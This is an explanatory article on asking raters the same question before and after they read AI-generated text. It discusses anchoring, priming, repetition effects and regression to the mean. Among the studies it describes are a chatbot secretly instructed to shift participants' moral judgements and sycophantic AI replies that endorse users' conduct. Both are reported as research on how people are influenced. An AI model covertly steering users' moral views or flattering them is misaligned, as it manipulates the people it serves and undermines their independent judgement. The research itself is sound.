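# Asking the same question before and after raters see AI-generated text

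## The same question asked twice: setting and terms

In human evaluation of AI-generated text, people called raters or annotators read what an AI system has written and answer questions about it, such as whether a summary is accurate or which of two replies is better. Their answers are useful only if they reflect the judgement the researcher set out to measure, and reading a text can change that judgement. For example, someone who has just read a confident AI opinion about a family quarrel may judge the quarrel differently than they would have alone.

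One remedy is to ask raters the question both before and after they see the material that might sway them, and to treat the first answer as uncontaminated, since the material can't have influenced it. Whether the first answer is the right one to use depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Asking early may also affect the second answer. Most of the evidence on this comes from survey research and political science, where experimenters have long argued about asking people the same question twice.

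### How people rate generated text

Researchers assess generated text in three broad ways: automatic metrics (formulas that compute a quality score), AI judges (language models prompted to assess a text) and human evaluation (people judging by a given guideline). These definitions come from *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Over that period, the share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using AI judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Researchers now also use human ratings to test AI judges, usually by comparing the judges' scores with people's.

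The questions come in a few formats. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues hand-coded the evaluation procedures of 284 papers on long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers. Pairwise comparisons, in which the rater picks the better of two texts, appeared in 22%. Likert scales, which offer a fixed range of options (for example, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), also appeared in 22%, and numeric scales in 21%. Some studies collect more than one kind of answer on the same material. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike different models' answers are, raters scored single responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality and also marked a strong or weak preference between two responses to the same prompt.

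*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports the complaint that scales for judging a text in isolation are unintuitive and produce low agreement. It also reports that choosing between texts eases the problem somewhat, and cites comparisons in which the two methods ranked systems in much the same order.

The papers that Mei and colleagues coded used a median of three raters per item. Among papers that explained how they settled disagreements, majority vote was the most common method, followed by averaging. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because people value different things in a text and start from different points of reference. Adding raters reduces the effect of individual slips and quirks, but it helps much less when the same page pushes every rater's answer in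 the same direction, because the average shifts too.

A small influence on voters can matter because the differences between leading AI models are small. Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Every major laboratory uses Arena, and its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The scores are Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the top two models scored 1,527 and 1,520. Under the standard Elo formula, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of direct contests, so the result would reverse if two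 voters in every hundred changed sides. IT之家 treats gaps within the margin of error as ties and notes that the ranking reflects users' subjective preference, not absolute ability.

Developers also use ratings to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. If something on the page swayed the raters, their swayed preferences train the reward model and, through it, the language model.

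### One dilemma, two answers

In an invented example, a man writes that he promised to look after his sister's dog for two weeks but pulled out two days before her flight because friends had offered him a place on a sailing trip. A rater reads his account and answers the question "How far was the writer at fault?" with a 7, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely). The rater then reads in an AI reply to the man that he had every right to change his plans and that his sister should have arranged a backup. Asked the same question again, with the same wording and scale, the rater answers 5.

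The moment at which the rater sees the reply is the *exposure*. The 7 is the *first rating* and the 5 is the *second rating*. The *gap* is the second rating minus the first:

gap = 5 − 7 = −2

A negative gap here means that the rater has become more lenient towards the man. A gap of zero means only that the rater gave the same number both times. The rater may have found the reply worthless or found a good argument on each side.

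The wording has to stay the same because changing the question can change the answer by itself. Schoch, Yang and Ji warned in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (2020) that phrasing could tilt ratings of generated text. For example, asking "how much more fluent" one sentence is than another suggests to the rater that it is more fluent. Only 8 of the 51 human evaluations they examined reported the wording of their questions. If the rater in the dog case was asked "How far was he at fault?" before the reply and "Was he really so much to blame?" after it, nobody could tell how much of the −2 came from the reply.

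The *target judgement* is the judgement an evaluation is meant to measure, and the two ratings don't settle what that is. If a company wants to know whether its model judges quarrels the way people do, its target is what people think unaided, and the 7 is closer to that than the 5. If it wants to know what users will believe after they have asked the model for advice, it needs the 5. The ratings also don't show why the rater moved. The point about a backup may have been a fair one that the rater had missed, or the rater may have drifted towards the verdict on the page, which psychologists call anchoring.

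With several raters, the procedure gives a gap for each one. For example, three raters might give 7, 4 and 6 before seeing the reply and 5, 4 and 3 afterwards. The gaps are −2, 0 and −3, and the average rating falls from about 5.7 to 4. If the researcher counts any score above 5 as "at fault" and takes a majority vote, the man is at fault by two votes to one before the reply, and all three raters find him not at fault afterwards. The average drops by less than two points on an eleven-point scale, but the label in the dataset changes. A larger move, from 10 to 6, would leave a rater's yes-or-no label the same. A study that records only the label will therefore exaggerate some shifts and miss others.

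### Questions about the case and questions about the text

Nobody can rate a text before reading it. The rater in the example could have a view of the man's conduct before seeing the AI reply, but not of the reply itself. The procedure therefore takes two forms, depending on what the question is about.

In *form A*, as in the dog dispute, the question is about the case, and the AI text might bias the answer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used form A with live conversations instead of a written reply. Their 53 participants read short accounts of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral each was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their view, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral,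 non-moral conversation. They rated the same cases again straight away and about two weeks later. The first rating also determined which way the persuading chatbot argued, which was for leniency if the participant had started above the midpoint of the scale and for severity if below.

In *form B*, the question is about the text, and the contaminant is something the rater learns later. The dog dispute becomes form B if the question is changed to "How good is this reply?" The rater reads the AI reply and scores it. The researcher then reveals something else, such as a rival reply to the same man or an AI judge's score, and asks for the rating again. The exposure is now this reveal, and the AI reply, which was the contaminant in form A, is now what the rater judges.

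*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), a study of image descriptions for blind and low-vision readers, is a clear example of form B. Sighted participants saw a Wikipedia article and a description of one of its images, without the image, which put them in roughly the position of a blind reader. They answered five questions about the description, then saw the image and answered four of the questions again. The researchers dropped the remaining question, about how easily the reader could imagine the picture, because it makes little sense to ask someone who is looking at it. Both forms need questions that mean the same thing before and after the exposure, a condition that is easy to overlook and that some questions don't meet.

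*ContextRef* (2023), a test set for automatic measures of description quality, used nearly the same sequence, except that once the image appeared, participants could see their earlier answers and chose whether to keep or change them. A second rating collected this way is an explicit revision of the first, whereas one collected with the earlier answer hidden is closer to a fresh judgement, though the rater may remember the earlier answer. Reports of such studies need to state whether raters could see their earlier answers.

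Researchers can also reveal a claim about where the text came from. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had Japanese readers judge the author of a letter, speech or story on qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, highlighted the supposed AI sentences, and asked the same questions again. The percentages were fictitious, since AI had written all the texts. The questions concerned the author more than the text, but the readers had only the text to go on.

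Form B protects against less than form A does. Raters have already read the AI reply when they first score it, so the first rating includes any influence from the reply's confident tone and length, and excludes only the influence of what is revealed afterwards. A researcher who worries that the text itself is persuasive can sometimes rephrase the question so that raters can answer it before they see the reply. For example, "Is the reply right about who was at fault?" can become "Who was at fault?", and the researcher can then compare the rater's answer with the verdict in the reply. Questions about the reply's tone or clarity can't be rephrased this way.

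### Asking once, asking twice, and separate groups

Asking the same question twice is one of several designs, whose names come mostly from survey experiments. In a *post-only design*, each rater answers once, after the exposure, and the researcher compares groups randomly assigned to different exposures. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes this as still the default in political science. In a *pre-post design*, each rater answers both before and after the exposure. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) uses "repeated measure" for all designs that measure the same outcome more than once.

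*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a post-only experiment similar to the dog dispute. Each of 804 participants read an interpersonal dilemma and then a randomly assigned AI reply, which either endorsed the writer's conduct or did not. They then imagined themselves as the writer and rated once, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of one reply relative to the other. It doesn't show what participants would have thought with no reply, so it can't establish which reply changed their ratings.

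Separate groups can supply that missing baseline without anyone answering twice. One group reads only the man's account and scores his fault, and another reads the account and the AI reply before scoring. If raters are assigned at random and there are enough of them, the difference between the group averages estimates the reply's average effect. The same arrangement works for form B. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers in one condition learned whether and how the author had used AI before they gave an article a star rating, whereas Nakano and colleagues' readers learned it between two ratings. With separate groups, researchers can't measure the gap between two ratings for any individual. An average shift of −2 could mean that everyone lowered their score by two points, or that a fifth of the raters went from 10 to 0 and the rest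 didn't change.

Researchers can also add a comparison group to a pre-post design. Everyone rates the man's fault twice, and in between, half of them read the AI reply while the other half read something unrelated. The estimate is the average change among those who read the AI reply minus the average change among the rest, which removes any drift caused by the passage of time or by answering again.

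*Within-subject* is a looser term, though Liu and Zhang reserve it for experiments in which each person goes through two opposing conditions in turn and answers after each. The experiment by Teng and colleagues was within-subject in that sense, since every participant used both the persuasive and the neutral chatbot, and it was also pre-post. Such designs run into *carryover*, the influence of an earlier condition or item on answers given under a later one. Carryover can affect first ratings too. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, each reader judged four texts and saw a disclosure about AI after every one, so by the second text they had good reason to expect another. They first rated that text before its own disclosure, but after the first text's disclosure had already raised the subject of AI.

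## Anchoring, priming and learning from a text

In the dog dispute, a rater scored the man's fault at 7 out of 10, read an AI reply that took his side, and then lowered the score to 5. The reply could have caused that drop through anchoring, priming or learning. In *anchoring*, a value or verdict the person has already seen pulls their judgement towards it by more than its information warrants. In *priming*, something seen earlier changes an answer by bringing certain considerations to mind. In *learning*, the content changes an answer by supplying relevant information.

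### Three replies to the same man

Suppose the AI reply gives only a verdict, such as "I'd put your fault at 3 out of 10", and the rater's answer then drops from 7 to 5. The drop may be only partly anchoring, even though the rater has learned nothing new about the quarrel. If the rater has reason to think the AI judges quarrels well, its verdict is evidence, and it makes sense to move some way towards it. Anchoring is only the movement beyond what that evidence justifies.

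A different reply might give no verdict and talk at length about how rarely a group of old friends can all get away together. The rater already knew about the sailing trip but is now thinking more about it and less about the broken promise, so a drop to 5 would be priming.

Or suppose the man had mentioned that a neighbour had agreed to take the dog, but the rater skimmed that line. If an AI reply pointed to the line and the rating dropped to 5, the drop would count as learning, because the man did less harm if the dog had somewhere to go.

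Anchoring is an error by definition. Learning isn't, but it can still mislead the rater, who would have reasoned sensibly from something untrue if the AI had invented the neighbour. Priming can help or mislead, since the reply may remind the rater of something that deserves weight or make something trivial seem important. But if the researcher wants to know what people think unaided, all three contaminate the answer, even when the rater learns a true and relevant fact.

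Real replies usually mix these influences. In the original example, "he had every right to change his plans" is a verdict, while "his sister should have arranged a backup" is a consideration that the rater may or may not have already thought of. Researchers can't tell from a single gap of −2 how much each contributed. To separate their effects, they need to show several versions of the reply to separate groups of raters.

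### The wheel and the anchoring index

The classic demonstration of anchoring used a number irrelevant to the question. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that when an experimenter simply mentions a number, people may suspect that the experimenter chose it for a reason, and that spinning a wheel removes this suspicion.

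Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this kind of result into a measurement. The anchoring index compares how far apart the answers are with how far apart the anchors were:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the median answers were as far apart as the anchors.

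To choose the anchors, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a calibration group answer with no anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th. Each anchor is then about equally extreme relative to the unanchored answers, so different questions can be compared. In the dog dispute, a calibration group might score the man's fault without seeing any reply, with 3 at the 15th percentile and 9 at the 85th. Other raters would first say whether his fault was above or below one of those numbers and then give their own score. If the median score was 5 with the low anchor and 7 with the high anchor, the index would be (7 − 5) / (9 − 3), or about 0.33.

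The index measures how far the anchors pull people's answers, and whether that pull is an error depends on where the anchors came from. An index of 0.33 is all error if a wheel produced the 3 and the 9, but it might be too low if the numbers came from people who had studied the quarrel closely.

### Which effects replicate

Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 well-known effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It tested anchoring with four questions, including the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, using anchors that were clearly too low or too high. Every sample showed a statistically significant effect on every question. The pooled effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.93 in the original study.

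Many people had only a vague idea of the answers to those questions. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results of many kinds and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when people saw it without comparing it with anything, and when it measured something different from the question. The smaller effect of random numbers suggests that some of the movement in ordinary anchoring experiments comes from people treating the number as a hint, which could be learning by the definitions above.

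*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, varied the conditions directly and also found that less informative anchors had weaker effects. The effect was stronger when anchors were more extreme or people were busy with another task, and weaker when people felt they knew more about the subject. Putting a page break between the anchor and the question made little or no difference. Showing raters an AI verdict on one screen and asking for their score on the next is therefore unlikely to reduce anchoring much.

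Priming has replicated much less reliably, at least for subtle cues. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people estimated the time of day in four photographs, two of which contained an American flag for half the participants. In the original study, people who had seen the flags then expressed more conservative views, an effect of 0.50 standard deviations. In the repetition, the effect was 0.03. Klein and colleagues also repeated a study in which a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire had raised support for the existing social system by 0.80 standard deviations, and they found no effect. Because other parts of the session might have weakened the cues, they also checked people who had done these tasks first, and still found no effect.

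Cues that people notice can change their answers. In the same project, participants agreed more with a quotation when it was credited to George Washington than to Osama bin Laden, with a pooled effect of 0.32. Whether that is priming or learning is debatable, since people may use the speaker's identity to work out what the quotation means. A logo beside an AI reply is more like the flag cue. A paragraph arguing that friendship matters more than dog-sitting is much harder to miss, so the failure of flags and banknotes is weak evidence about its effect.

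### Why numbers pull, and what changes once a rater has answered

Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. Their explanations lead to different predictions about people who formed a judgement before seeing the anchor, such as raters giving a second rating.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a sensible answer and stop too early. People can also produce the anchor themselves. When students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

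On this explanation, a rater who has settled on 7 uses that first rating as an anchor. When shown an AI verdict of 3, the rater adjusts from 7 towards 3 but stops early, and so is influenced less by the verdict than someone who saw it before rating.

According to *selective accessibility*, an anchor influences people by changing which reasons come to mind. A rater who is asked whether the man's fault is above or below 3 considers whether it might be 3, and so thinks of reasons for leniency. Those reasons are still in mind when the rater picks a score. On this account, anchoring is a form of priming that starts from a number. A rater who answered 7 earlier may remember that score and repeat it without looking for reasons, so the answer doesn't shift. But a rater who thinks the case through again will draw on the lenient reasons, and having answered before will do much less to prevent a shift.

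According to the *scale distortion* account, the anchor changes how people use the numbers but not their opinion. A 7 sounds harsh next to a 3, so a rater whose view of the man hasn't changed may now express it as a 5. An earlier judgement doesn't prevent this unless the rater remembers the number and sticks to it. Answers given in words, or choices between two actions, should not shift.

In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant numbers strongly shifted doctors' judgements of risk, but treatment choices were no different after a low anchor than after a high one. Making doctors accountable for their judgements didn't reduce the anchoring. These results fit scale distortion but don't prove it, because a real change in perceived risk may also be too small to change the best treatment. They give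 researchers a reason to ask for a choice as well as a number.

Tests have not fully supported any of the explanations. If anchoring occurs because people stop adjusting too early, giving them less time should leave their answers closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, did not find this effect in four studies with 898 people. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies that replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two options. They propose discarding the current model but still think some version of adjustment is the most promising explanation. The metastudy's results also fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility.

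Most of this evidence comes from people who saw the anchor before answering anything, so the expectations about second ratings are mainly inferences. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) came a little closer to testing them. Its 289 participants saw an anchor either before or after some background information and then made an estimate. The anchor appeared to influence estimates less when it came after the information. But nobody gave an estimate before seeing the anchor, so the experiment did not test whether answering first has the same effect.

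The measure is also flawed. Wu and colleagues divided the distance between estimate and anchor by the distance between true value and anchor, and credited this formula to Jacowitz and Kahneman, whose index is different. If the true value is 100 and the anchor is 20, an estimate of 60 scores 0.5 whether the anchor lowered the person's estimate from 100 or the person would have guessed 60 anyway. The study had no group without an anchor, so it can't distinguish these cases. It also reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but its own averages and spreads imply about 0.79. The result is at most a hint that late anchors are weaker.

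### When following a verdict is reasonable

Collins objects to calling it anchoring bias when people follow an AI's advice. He criticizes a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that supported this, but on the real task it was right only about 60% of the time. When it was wrong, workers who saw its prediction did worse than workers without the AI, and the experimenters counted this as anchoring bias. Collins notes that workers with the AI also did better when it was right. They could have avoided all harm from its mistakes only by ignoring it completely, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told.

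A calculation shows how much depends on the stated accuracy. Suppose a worker thinks a student has a 65% chance of passing, and the AI predicts a fail. Assume that the AI is equally accurate for students who pass and students who fail, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds of a pass after the advice = odds before × (AI's error rate / AI's accuracy)

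Before the AI's prediction, the odds of passing are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the AI is 85% accurate, they fall to 1.86 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.33, which is a 25% chance of passing, and the worker should switch to predicting a fail. If it is 60% accurate, the chance of passing is still 55%, and the worker should stay with a pass. If it is 50% accurate, it is no better than guessing, and the chance stays at 65%. A worker who believed the experimenters and switched made a mistake about the student because the accuracy figure was false.

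A study of whether people move too far therefore has to vary how reliable the verdict is while keeping the verdict itself the same. The researcher could truthfully tell some participants that the verdict was drawn at random, and others that it came from an adviser that has been right 60% or 85% of the time. Any average movement towards the random verdict is anchoring. For the advisers, the researcher can compare the movement with what the record justifies, and may find that people move too little. The study needs both cases where the adviser is right and cases where it is wrong, because looking only at its mistakes makes all reliance on it seem harmful.

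The dog dispute is harder because there is no agreed score against which to check an adviser's record. Researchers can still test for anchoring with a random verdict. If raters know that the 3 was drawn at random and still move towards it, they are anchoring. How far they should move towards a thoughtful AI's 3 is a moral disagreement that no experiment on raters can settle. Collins's objection also doesn't make the second rating a better measure of unaided opinion, because a rater who reasonably defers to the AI no longer reports what they would have thought alone.

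### Rating chatbot replies beside a reply scored 100

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) ran an early test of anchoring in ratings of generated text, reported in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They had 77 crowd workers rate chatbot replies to Reddit conversations for readability (fluent, grammatical and easy to understand) and coherence (relevant to the conversation). Workers could give any number as a rating. About half also saw a reference reply, labelled with a score of 100 on both qualities. Earlier researchers had recommended such references because they made ratings more consistent, but Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the consistency came from anchoring. They also varied whether workers rated the two qualities on one screen or one at a time.

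The table gives the average ratings and the agreement between workers, measured by intraclass correlation. The correlation is close to 1 when workers give the same reply similar scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common.

| Questions | Reference reply | Average rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | No | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
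| Both on one screen | Yes | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One per screen | No | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One per screen | Yes | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

In both layouts, ratings were closer to 100 when workers saw the reference text. Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly for readability when workers answered one question per screen. Santhanam and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they can't tell whether the number 100 or the reference text caused the change.

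The higher agreement could also come from raters sharing a common unit. When raters may use any number, one person's 50 can be another's 80, and a reference is included to give them the same unit. That would raise agreement even if nobody anchored, whereas a pull towards 100 wouldn't necessarily raise it. If every worker moved every score halfway to 100, the differences between replies would shrink along with the differences between workers, and the correlation would stay the same. The higher averages are therefore better evidence for anchoring than the higher agreement is, though they too might reflect workers learning which numbers to use.

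The study had no independent measure of how good the replies were, so it can't show which ratings were more accurate. Higher agreement doesn't show this either, because raters can agree by relying on the same source. Suppose three raters in the dog dispute would give 7, 4 and 6 unaided. They all see an AI verdict of 3, and each moves halfway towards it, to 5, 3.5 and 4.5. They now agree more closely, with the range of their scores down from 3 points to 1.5, but their average has fallen from about 5.7 to 4.3. If all three copied the AI's score, they would agree perfectly and the researcher would learn nothing about their own opinions.

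An anchor can also favour one system over another. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher who has built a model that rewrites sentences in a formal style and who needs examples of formal writing for the raters' instructions. After months of reading the model's output, the researcher unwittingly picks examples that resemble it. Raters then judge the model and its rival against those examples. They might well agree that the researcher's model is better, because they all read the same instructions.

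## What the gap between the two ratings measures

When a rater in the dog dispute lowers their rating from 7 to 5 after reading the AI reply, the reply may not account for the whole −2. Answering a question once can change how someone answers it again, and people often give a slightly different number the second time for no particular reason. Simple algebra can distinguish these influences.

Let θ (the Greek letter theta) stand for the rater's unaided judgement. The first rating is

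R1 = θ + e1

and the second rating is

R2 = θ + A + L + K + e2

A is the shift from anchoring and priming, and L is the shift from learning. K is the *repetition effect*, the change that comes from having answered before, whatever the rater saw in between. The two e terms are noise, such as slips, passing moods and indecision between neighbouring numbers. Subtracting the first rating from the second removes θ:

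R2 − R1 = A + L + K + (e2 − e1)

If noise pushes ratings up as often as down, it averages out over many raters:

average gap = average A + average L + average K

So the average gap measures more than contamination. The rater's −2 could be the sum of −1 from anchoring, −1.5 from learning and +0.5 from repetition. Even if anchoring and learning both count as contamination, the +0.5 comes from the researcher asking twice, not from the reply.

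Opposite shifts can also cancel out. Suppose half the raters go from 8 to 6 and the other half from 4 to 6. The average gap is zero, although every rater moved by two points and the two halves now agree. The same can happen within one person, if a lenient verdict in the reply lowers the score by a point and a damaging fact in the reply raises it by as much.

If researchers average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their direction, raters who moved in opposite directions no longer cancel out, but neither does the noise. Even if nobody's opinion changes, the average gap is about 1.1 points when each rating carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The average size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much people's ratings change when they have read nothing.

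### Movement without any exposure

In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate how far they believed 21 false claims, from 0 to 10, and to rate them again three weeks later. One claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mainly made of meat. Only half the participants read a correction after each first rating. Some earlier researchers had reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthens it.

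In the first experiment, with 388 people, about 13% of those who had read a correction raised their belief in the average claim by two points or more, compared with 24% of those who had read no correction. The 13% would look like backfire without that comparison. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 532 people, who, unlike those in the first, were assigned to the two groups at random. Apparent backfire was also more common for claims that people rated inconsistently when they had read no correction, as we would expect if it came from noise.

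The uncorrected groups also provide an estimate of K. Their average belief in the false claims rose by 0.22 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. Swire-Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find repeated statements more believable.

Repetition affects other kinds of question differently. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, report that people new to intelligence tests gain as much as three to five points on a second attempt, even without feedback on the first. On personality tests, people generally appear better adjusted the second time, perhaps because they have worked out what the test is for.

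Time can change answers too. Campbell and Stanley describe a study from 1940 in which students read Nazi propaganda between two attitude tests. France fell while they were reading it, which probably did more to change their attitudes than the propaganda did. World events matter little in a twenty-minute rating session, but raters get tired and their standards drift. Strictly, such changes need a separate term, since they would happen even if raters hadn't answered the question before.

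Three weeks is also far longer than the interval in most rating studies. Raters who answer again after a few minutes may remember their number and repeat it, and someone who misread the man's account the first time probably still misunderstands it. Their ratings should therefore change less at random than those in the misinformation study. A study needs its own comparison group to measure how much less.

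### Raters chosen for extreme first answers

Noise distorts the gap more when researchers look only at raters with unusually high or low first ratings. A rater who answers 10 may think the man is entirely at fault, or may think the right answer is 8 but have been in a harsh mood. Noise raised more of the very high first ratings than it lowered, so these raters' second ratings will be lower on average, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

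Campbell and Stanley illustrate it with artificial test scores. The average is 10 on both tests, the spread doesn't change, and the correlation between the tests is 0.5. Students who score 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, halfway back to the mean, although nobody has learned anything. The rule is:

expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

Here that gives 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 8.5. Likewise, students who scored 7 on the *second* test averaged 8.5 on the first, so someone who looked only at those students would conclude that scores were falling.

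A study of AI influence can easily run into this problem. Suppose the average rating of the man's fault is 5, the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.5, and the AI reply scores his fault at 3. To test whether the AI can persuade people who disagree with it, a researcher picks out the raters who first answered 9. By the rule above, their second ratings will average 7 even if they ignore the reply, so the researcher would record a two-point move towards the AI's score.

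In the chatbot study by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whichever side of the midpoint people had started on, so regression to the mean shifted ratings in the same direction as persuasion. The neutral conversations are therefore an essential comparison, because ratings of those cases should regress by about as much.

Selecting people on a noisy measure causes problems even when the measure isn't the rating itself. *Regressive research*, a paper on studies of unconscious mental processes, discusses researchers who test whether participants were aware of something and then analyse only the "unaware" ones. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would be a random half of the participants, and many of them would have been aware. Similarly, if a researcher asks raters whether the reply influenced them and keeps only those who say it didn't, the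 remaining raters will include many whom it did influence, unless the question separates the two groups well.

None of this biases the average gap for a complete group of raters. If a random sample judges the man harshly, there is no particular reason to expect its average to fall. Researchers who want to study extreme raters can sort everyone into bands by first rating, then randomly choose who in each band reads the reply. Both halves of a band should regress equally, so the difference between them is the effect of the reply. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, on trials of pain treatments, recommends this kind of stratified randomisation. It also suggests measuring people several times before treatment, since a single measurement may catch someone during a flare-up.

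Regression also makes the gap an imprecise measure for comparing groups. If the two sets of ratings have the same spread and a correlation below 0.5, the gaps vary more from person to person than the second ratings do, so subtracting the first rating adds more noise than it removes. Campbell and Stanley usually prefer analysis of covariance, which uses each person's first rating to predict their second and then compares how far the groups' second ratings differ from those predictions.

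### Separating the pull of a verdict from its content

To isolate A, researchers can give all raters the same information and randomly vary a verdict or number that contains none. If some raters see a high number and others a low one, the difference between their average ratings is

(A_high + L + K) − (A_low + L + K) = A_high − A_low

Learning and repetition drop out, as long as they don't depend on which number the rater saw.

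*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) used this approach with experienced legal professionals, who decided on a sentence after seeing a sentencing demand. Their sentences moved towards the demand even when they knew it was random or had produced it themselves by throwing dice. Expertise didn't reduce the effect. In a further experiment, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one. The number therefore seems to have primed the arguments, which is why A covers both anchoring and priming. Randomising a number can separate these two effects from learning, but it can't show how much of the shift comes from each.

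In the dog dispute, every rater could read the same reply and then draw a card marked 3 or 9. To measure learning as well, the researcher could add a new fact to half the copies of the reply, for example that a neighbour had agreed to take the dog. In invented results, raters without the fact average 5.8 after drawing a 3 and 6.6 after drawing a 9, while raters with the fact average 4.6 and 5.4. Drawing a 9 instead of a 3 raises the average by 0.8, and the fact lowers it by 1.2. The fact has to be missing from the man's own account, or some of the 1.2 could come from reminding raters of something they had already read.

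A randomly drawn card probably influences raters less than a verdict from an AI they take seriously, since less informative anchors have weaker effects. The experiment also cannot detect any priming by the reply's own sentences, because everyone reads them.

Real verdicts are harder to classify than dice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, everyone read advice for or against pushing, either as a verdict alone or as a verdict with an argument. The table shows how many then judged that pushing was right.

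| Source named to participants | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| A moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| A moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |

ChatGPT's verdict alone made a difference of 54 percentage points. Adding the argument didn't significantly change either percentage, and the difference was slightly smaller with it. Yet people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible when it came with an argument, with an average of 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 without one. Asking raters whether an AI argued well is therefore a poor way to find out whether its arguments influenced them.

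Anchoring doesn't account for all of the 54 points. Some people may have treated the advice as evidence about what is right, and the experiment had no random verdict for comparison. The arguments about sacrificing one person to save five were also general, so they gave participants few new facts. A reply that revealed something new about a quarrel might have a larger effect. The effect may also be overstated, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 1,269 people who could correctly identify the advice and its source afterwards, which excluded people who hadn't taken it in.

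### The Solomon four-group design

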